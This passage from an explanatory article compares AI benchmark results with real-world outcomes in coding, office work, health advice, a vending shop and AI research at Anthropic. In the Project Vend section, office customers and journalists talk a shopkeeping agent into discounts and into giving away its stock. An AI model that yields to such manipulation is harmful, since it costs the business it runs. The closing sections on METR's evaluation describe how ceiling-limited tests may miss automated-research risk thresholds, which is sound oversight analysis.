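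The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it can't be compared with the results of the earlier trials, which compared people working with and without AI. Its size also depends on how quickly progress slows during the day. Suppose Opus 4.6 users had cut the script's runtime by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight. If Fable 5 users reached 52% after 4.4 hours, they would count as 1.8 times as fast, even though their scripts were only slightly better at that point. On a task where progress stays steady, the same ratio would mean a much larger difference in the result.

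Fable 5 looked less impressive in developers' ordinary work. During the export-control shutdown that Hua studied, most of its users in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that the switch hardly changed how often their code was merged. Five other model upgrades in 2026 did not reliably increase merged work either. Starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect than switching to a better model.

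These results are compatible with the pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so there was probably less to lose. A merge count also misses some benefits of a better model, such as finishing the same work in an afternoon instead of a day or taking on a harder problem. And even with a better model, a project can't merge code faster than its maintainers can review it. If review limits the work, the benchmark may have measured the models correctly and the developers may be using them well, but the organisation around them hasn't changed enough to benefit.

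### Epoch AI's own office work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested agents on its staff's own tasks. The agents worked alone, so user error could not have affected the results. The two leading models still met only 65% of the rubric items on average, and none of their work was usable without changes.

Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Benchmarks rarely include the second kind of work. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart cluttered with too much information, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one.

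Models that score 65% may have passed the easier items on each rubric, and the remaining items may take much longer to master, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job or that automation is about two thirds complete. Hong and colleagues suggest this as a reason AI's economic impact lags behind its benchmark scores, since someone still has to find and fix every mistake.

In the November follow-up, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Their lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, would have suggested a better result. However, a pass-or-fail standard can hide a lot of improvement.

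Epoch is also a small research organisation with its own house style, and its staff judged work that they normally do themselves. An insurance office with more routine work might accept a larger share of what the models produce. Many people use these systems to write drafts that they then correct, and the test doesn't show whether this would save an employee time.

### Health advice: a good model and a confused user

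A University of Oxford trial tested what happens when members of the public use a model that does well by itself (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). The trial used models from 2024 that had high scores on medical exam questions.

The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios that doctors had written. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would, such as a search engine.

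| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, so roughly half of the fall from 95% to 34% happened because the model didn't suggest the right condition, often because the user hadn't mentioned important symptoms. One participant with gallstones, for example, didn't say where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. The other half happened because participants left the right condition out of their answers even though it had come up in the conversation.

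These two losses have different causes. A test that supplies every symptom is too easy to show how well a model advises patients, because a doctor has to ask about symptoms. This is a flaw in the benchmark if its developers present it as a test of medical advice, but not if they claim only to test medical knowledge. When a person overlooks a correct suggestion, the problem is mainly how they used the model. A clearer answer might still have helped, since models often listed several possibilities and left the participant to choose.

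A language model playing the patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, much more often than people did, so testing with simulated patients understated the problem.

The results may not hold for current models, whose questions might be better. The participants were also imagining an illness, whereas someone in real pain would know where it hurt but might be too frightened to describe it well.

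A later study of clinics in Nairobi had a better result with trained users. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared clinicians with and without a GPT-4o assistant across 39,849 patient visits. The assistant read the clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

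Clinicians know which symptoms matter and can judge a warning, and these clinics also trained their staff to use the assistant. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, helped conduct the study. The users, the task and the set-up all differ from those in Oxford, so the comparison can't show which of them accounts for the different results. But it does show that a model of that generation could contribute more to health care than the poor result in Oxford suggested.

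### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending machine business over many months. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the original paper (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. The model's worst run ended below $500, which was already a sign in simulation that it was unreliable.

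In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model found suppliers and chose products, and Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model bought metal cubes that an employee had asked for and sold them at a loss. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

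Much of the difference probably comes from these customers. In Vending-Bench, a formula determines how many drinks people buy at a given price, and nobody can argue with the agent. In the office, customers asked for discounts, made strange requests and sometimes tried to trick the shopkeeper for fun. The simulation was an easy test because it left out people whose wishes conflicted with the interests of the business.

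Anthropic's employees were unusual customers because many of them enjoy finding a model's weaknesses. People who just wanted a drink would probably have cost the shop less. The result also comes from a single run of one month in one shop, and even in the simulation the same model could make money in one run and lose it in the next.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase that used newer models, better records of customers and costs, and stricter procedures for quoting prices. Weeks with a loss became rare. The models and the set-up had both changed, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. But customers could still exploit the agent. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a version of the shop in their newsroom, they persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

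### When use runs ahead of the tests

Benchmarks can also make AI look less useful than it is. An agent that leaves one error in a long report may fail a strict test, but an employee might fix the error in five minutes. A benchmark also stops showing progress once models score near the top.

Anthropic described this second problem in August 2026. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in a risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident that the speedup was below twofold, because models had begun to reach the ceiling of its most concrete tests and it could no longer use them to rule out a larger effect.

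Simple usage figures are a poor substitute for measuring productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code each engineer contributed per day had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because a line count doesn't measure quality. If an agent writes 400 lines where an engineer would have written 50, the count rises eightfold but the program does the same thing.

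METR combined several kinds of evidence to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they had employee surveys and results for unreleased models.

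METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

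METR looked beyond benchmarks, but the estimate of the pace comes from an index of benchmark scores. The index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of other companies.

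The interviews and internal records are the most important evidence about what caused the acceleration, but readers can't check much of it. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

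Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) overstates the result. It describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the result applies only to well-specified tasks. Models might be improving more slowly, or not much faster than before, at the kind of open-ended work Epoch tested.

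The assessment nevertheless changed how METR judged Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that relies on tests where models already score at the ceiling may recognise such a threshold only after models have passed it.

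### Telling the causes apart

The design of a comparison determines which explanations for a gap are possible.

| Comparison | Could the test be too easy? | Could people be using the system badly? | Could adoption be too slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone on real tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Researchers randomly give people access | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Results for a whole company or economy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

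In METR's first trial, developers used AI tools on most of the tasks where METR allowed them, so slow adoption can't explain why those tasks took longer.

Results for a whole company are the hardest to interpret. Suppose an agent halves the time it takes to settle a service date, as the tests predicted, but staff use it for only 10% of cases. Total working time falls by 5%, though it would fall by 50% if staff used the agent for every case. A manager who looks only at the total might wrongly conclude that the benchmark was misleading. To avoid this, the company needs to record how often staff use the agent and how much time they save when they do.

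If staff use the agent often but save little time, the company can give the same cases to people who know the agent well. If they save much more time than everyone else, the company needs better training or a better interface. If even they save no time, the benchmark probably left out something that makes the work hard.

Slow adoption is a weaker explanation in programming than in most other fields. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In the merger example, adoption could take much longer because the company would have to decide who is responsible for a wrong date, give the agent access to confidential files and change how payroll receives its data. A better model would do little to speed up these steps.
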